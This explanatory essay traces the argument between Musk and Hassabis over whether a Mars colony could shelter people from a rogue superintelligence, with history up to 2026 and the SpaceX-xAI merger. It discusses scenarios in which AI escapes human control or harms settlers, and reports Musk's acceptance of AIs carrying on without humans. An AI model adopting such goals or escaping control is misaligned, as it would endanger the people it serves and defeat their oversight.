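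Google was also trying to hire other AI researchers. In late 2012 it agreed to pay $44 million for the services of Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students, after an auction in which Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu also bid. By the end of that year, the Times reporters write, both Google and Facebook were trying to acquire DeepMind. Facebook apparently found the company without Musk's help, and Google probably would have too. His talk may have made Google interested some months earlier.

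The evidence that Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind is firmer. He heard about Google's plan at the end of 2013 and tried to raise money for a rival bid with Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal. Isaacson writes that during a party in Los Angeles, the two men shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. The bid never reached DeepMind's board, according to Business Insider.

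Mallaby says Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk did not have enough computers. Google had enough, and it accepted two conditions from DeepMind's founders: nobody could use their technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. News of Google's purchase came in January 2014. Metz and colleagues put the price at $650 million, and Fortune (2023) put it at $500 million. Musk made a profit on his shares but no longer had a stake that let him watch the company.

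### From the safety board to OpenAI

The oversight board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended, as did Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Musk concluded that the board was worthless, and according to Isaacson it never met again. The Ringer retells a story from Mallaby's book about a tour of SpaceX that summer. Hoffman pointed out a Skynet sticker on a server closet, a reference to the murderous AI in *The Terminator*, and Hassabis asked Musk to imagine what he would say if DeepMind had one.

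Isaacson writes as if this meeting drove Musk to look for other ways to counter Google. In his account, Musk gave up on the board, began hosting dinners about AI safety, and then went to see President Obama in May 2015 to argue for regulation. But the exact date given by the Times puts the meeting three months after Musk saw Obama, so that order is impossible. Musk was already looking for alternatives when he met the board.

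Hassabis came to see the meeting as a betrayal. In Mallaby's account, he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard against him. A few weeks after the July party, Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI grew out of that dinner, and its founders incorporated it as a nonprofit on 8 December 2015.

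Correspondence from the time connects OpenAI directly with DeepMind. Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind", because the new laboratory would be "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", he wrote in an email reproduced by TechYes from the trial exhibits. PC Gamer found Hassabis to be a huge theme of the founders' correspondence, which includes a warning that the odds of a good future are poor "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk described his purpose in similar terms in July 2026, when he told The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, and that this may have had the opposite effect, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

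In these explanations Musk talks about Google, Page and DeepMind, not Mars. The lunch contributed to OpenAI mainly by getting him involved with DeepMind, which he then lost to Page, whose views appalled him. OpenAI may not have needed even that involvement, since Musk's complaint says Altman proposed the laboratory to him, and Altman had already written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

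## What Musk and Hassabis did with the argument afterwards

Musk has never settled on one answer to Hassabis's argument. In 2014 he conceded that an AI would chase people to Mars, but by 2017 he could imagine cases in which it would not.

Musk's efforts to deal with AI in those years were on Earth. He lobbied Obama, helped found OpenAI, and wanted to tie AI systems closely to people so that they would carry out a person's will and not develop goals of their own. Isaacson writes that this aim became one of the reasons for Neuralink, Musk's company that makes chips to connect brains to computers. When OpenAI refused to become part of Tesla in 2018, Musk built up AI teams at his own companies. He would have had less reason to do any of this if he had trusted Mars to protect people from AI.

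### "Far more pressing"

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Musk invited Isaacson to Austin and asked him what could make AI safe. With AI coming, Musk wondered whether Twitter was worth so much of his time. He thought the time would be better spent launching Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, because reaching Mars was "now far more pressing", and making AI safe. "That's why I'm starting an AI company," he said of the second goal, referring to xAI.

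The two plans are compatible if Mars is only partial insurance, although a colony that an AI can reach is a poor reason to hurry there. Suppose again that a hostile superintelligence has a 10% chance of ruining Earth, and that a colony that may not be ready in time lowers the chance of losing both planets to 9.7%. Safety work would do as much good by lowering the original 10% by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who believes these numbers can want both, but should put most of the effort into AI safety. The faster AI improves, the less time remains to make the colony self-sustaining, which explains the word "pressing". Mars would also still insure against asteroids and wars.

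The argument is weakest where it moves from making AI safe to starting an AI company, because xAI could raise the 10% if it made its rivals hurry. Musk's motives were also mixed. Isaacson describes him as resentful at being left out of OpenAI after founding and funding it, and as worried that Microsoft's and Google's chatbots would absorb what he called the "woke-mind virus". His safety plan was to build an AI that seeks the truth above all. He hoped it would want to understand the universe and therefore preserve humanity as an interesting part of it.

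### Thiel's claim about 2024

In the interview excerpted in *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless*, Thiel says Musk took "until 2024 to process" Hassabis's remark. UnHerd quotes him more bluntly as saying, "2024 is the year Elon stopped believing in Mars." According to Thiel, Mars had been a political project, a place to build an alternative society, until Musk came to believe that the "socialist" US government and "woke AI" would follow him there. Musk then put his effort into electing Donald Trump.

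Hassabis had made a different argument, about a superintelligence that could destroy the settlers. A "woke" AI, in Thiel's sense, is a chatbot with politics that Musk dislikes, and it would reach Mars because settlers brought it or downloaded it. They could refuse it and train another, but that would not protect them from a superintelligence. The point about government is stronger and does not depend on AI. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states remain responsible for what their companies do in space, and a colony that depends on American supply ships can hardly defy Washington. Winning an election might help with woke AI or with government, but it would not stop a rogue AI.

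Even so, Thiel's dating is doubtful. Musk had conceded ten years earlier that AI could follow people to Mars, and he was already worried about "woke" chatbots and an AI apocalypse when he spoke to Isaacson in 2023. Thiel also hedges. He calls the story his "telling of the history", and when Douthat suggests that Musk pictured a new society on Mars, Thiel replies that he doesn't know whether the idea was ever that specific.

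Thiel's best evidence is that Musk told him "There's nowhere to go," but Musk could easily have meant that no other country would be better. In Grabien's *Peter Thiel*, an excerpt from Thiel's remarks, Thiel recalls Musk arguing that if Trump could not beat "the machine" in 2024, the machine would always win. Thiel says he had resisted believing that things were so bad that "you have to leave the country".

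Musk doesn't appear to have answered Thiel directly, but he went on promoting Mars. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's doomerist hobby is falling to sleep at night*, reports that in May 2024 he still pictured civilisation as a tiny candle in the dark that had yet to build a colony on Mars. In May 2025 he told Fox News that settling Mars was essential to civilisation's long-term survival. The same month, The Space Review reports, he told an audience at SpaceX's launch site that progress is measured by the time left until Mars has a self-sustaining civilisation. He planned to send 500 landers in 2033, each able to carry 300 tons.

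These plans show that Musk did not give up on Mars, though he may still have stopped expecting it to be politically independent. Because he sells rockets, he also has reasons to keep talking about Mars whatever he privately believes.

### Musk's answer in 2026

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised Hassabis's objection with Musk, almost unchanged. Patel said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would be on the ship to Mars, and asked why the danger wouldn't follow the settlers if Grok had "gone Terminator". Musk replied, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said that consciousness was what mattered, that most intelligence in the future would be artificial, and that it would be good for intelligence to continue, ideally including human intelligence.

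Musk did not deny that the AI would follow people to Mars, but he changed the colony's purpose from keeping people alive to preserving intelligence of any kind. Under the new purpose, a rogue AI on Mars is one of the things worth saving rather than a disaster. Patel asked whether this meant SpaceX's mission was for AIs to carry on if something happened to the humans. Musk said "Yeah", then added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

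Musk's position had moved some way towards that of Larry Page, whose indifference to human survival had once appalled him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* concludes that Musk is pro-human in theory but in practice is preparing for a future without humans. That is a little harsh, since Musk argued that people would survive. He thinks nobody could control an AI vastly more intelligent than humans, but that people can try to give it good values. In his view, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks and killing them would free only enough material for a trivial number of extra robots.

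Musk is in effect disputing the first premise of Hassabis's objection, that the AI has a reason to harm the settlers. Patel replied that people may not be as interesting as whatever an AI could make out of them. He also pointed out that seeking the truth about physics had not made Soviet physicists people he would want in power. Mowshowitz similarly argues that an AI would compare humans with every possible use of the same resources, not just with rocks. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities. His argument might still be right, but if it is, people would be as safe on Earth as on Mars.

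Musk sounded more worried by December. Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) reports that he named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats to humanity in an interview with the magazine Tablet. The first two are close to the list in Isaacson's account of the lunch, and AI is the threat Hassabis added. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of much of the interview, Musk argues that people should remain as a safety backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. He also liked a proposal he had heard years earlier at a safety conference in Puerto Rico, to have AI maximise the freedom of action of all humanity.

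In the same interview he suggested storing human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) reports that he fears a new dark age in which people forget how to maintain their technology, and that he hasn't explained how the archives would work. An archive is much easier to build than a colony because it needs no air. But it is useful only if survivors can reach and read it, so it would be of little use if an AI killed everyone.

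### One company for rockets and AI

By the time of Patel's interview, SpaceX had merged with xAI, which Fortune (2026) said made it "an AI company now". Musk predicted that within 36 months, by February 2029, space would be the cheapest place to run AI. He argued that solar panels produce about five times as much power in orbit as on Earth, and that data centres on Earth will run short of electricity. Mowshowitz flatly disagreed and cited a prediction market that gave the forecast a 19% chance, while Deutsche Bank considered the obstacles more a matter of engineering than physics. Musk also wants to make AI satellites on the Moon, using silicon and aluminium from its soil, and send them into deep space with an electromagnetic launcher.

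For now, SpaceX's AI business depends heavily on its competitors. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX computing by 2029, though the companies can reduce or cancel the commitment. The title is Musk's earlier description of Anthropic's AI. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in a private message that SpaceX could not compete with its AI rivals.

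This income could help pay for a colony that earns nothing. But it comes from speeding up AI, and Musk wanted to get to Mars before AI became a threat.

The merger also makes a Mars colony less independent of AI on Earth. Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, quotes Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team: "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up." Cantrell expects satellites to do much of the robots' processing, and in July SpaceX applied to launch 100,000 of them, partly to provide computing for AI devices on Earth and the Moon. If Mars follows the same pattern, settlers will move into a base that one company's AI has built and helps to run. That AI would not have to follow people to Mars, as it did in Hassabis's argument, because it would already be there. A flaw in it could disable machines on both planets at once, which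 would be a common-cause failure.

SpaceX could limit the danger by running air and water on simple, separate systems that nobody can update from Earth. The settlers would then have to maintain those systems with less help, and a small colony has few workers to spare. The danger would also depend on how carefully the company builds its AI. Mowshowitz writes that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by dismissing such teams as powerless and saying safety was everyone's job.

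### The Moon before Mars

In 2025 Musk described a Moon base as something SpaceX could build "along the way" to Mars. By July 2026 he had reversed the order. Zimmerman reports that SpaceX now aims to establish a Moon city within ten years, because the Moon is closer and the work would go faster, and that Musk hopes to start sending material to Mars within seven years. Zimmerman also reports that Musk aims to launch the first materials to both the Moon and Mars before the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the longer schedule.

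The Moon would be a worse refuge from a rogue AI than Mars. A radio signal gets there in about 1.3 seconds, so an AI on Earth could hold a nearly normal conversation with a settler, or steer a robot. A spacecraft can get there in about three days and doesn't have to wait for a launch window. Being so close to Earth would also make a colony easier to supply and rescue. The Moon would still be a good refuge from an asteroid hitting Earth.

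Musk's own forecasts leave little time to build either colony. In *Elon Musk on AI*, a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and people to lose control in about ten. That would be around 2036, just as SpaceX finished its Moon city and long before Mars could support itself. If he believes these forecasts, he can't be relying on Mars to protect people from AI while it takes control.

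Slowing AI down would help. In the same interview he proposed that rival laboratories review each other's most advanced models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Musk and Hassabis both backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Musk loses little by supporting a slowdown unless it reduces demand for the computing power he sells, but someone who took Hassabis's objection seriously would also support one.

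### Hassabis on AI and the stars

Hassabis now talks about AI as the way into space. In 2025 he told Wired that if everything went well, AGI would bring an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He thought this would "begin to happen in 2030" (Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*). A year later, in the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, he expected AGI around 2030 but allowed longer for the move into space. He said people would travel to the stars and use the resources of the solar system within 10, 20 or 30 years, "if we get the technology right".

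That condition matters because Hassabis does not think the laboratories are working under good conditions. He called the competition between them perhaps the most ferocious ever, with a race between the United States and China adding to it. He described a prisoners' dilemma in which every laboratory would be better off if all took more care, but any one can gain by releasing its model sooner. He would have preferred to build AGI slowly in a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took ten years longer. In the meantime, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, could have helped cure diseases. He also wants regulation that can change as quickly as the technology.

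Hassabis and Musk now agree on more than they did at lunch in 2012. Both expect AGI or something beyond it within years, think AI will play a large part in settling space, and want rival companies to cooperate on safety. They disagree about how much people can still decide. Musk thinks humans will lose control of AI and should try to give it values that leave room for them, while Hassabis calls himself a cautious optimist and says the outcome depends on what people do in the next few years. Hassabis also expects AGI to come first and make settlement possible, so if AGI went wrong, there would not yet be anywhere else to live. For Mars to serve as the refuge Musk described, the colony would have to come first.
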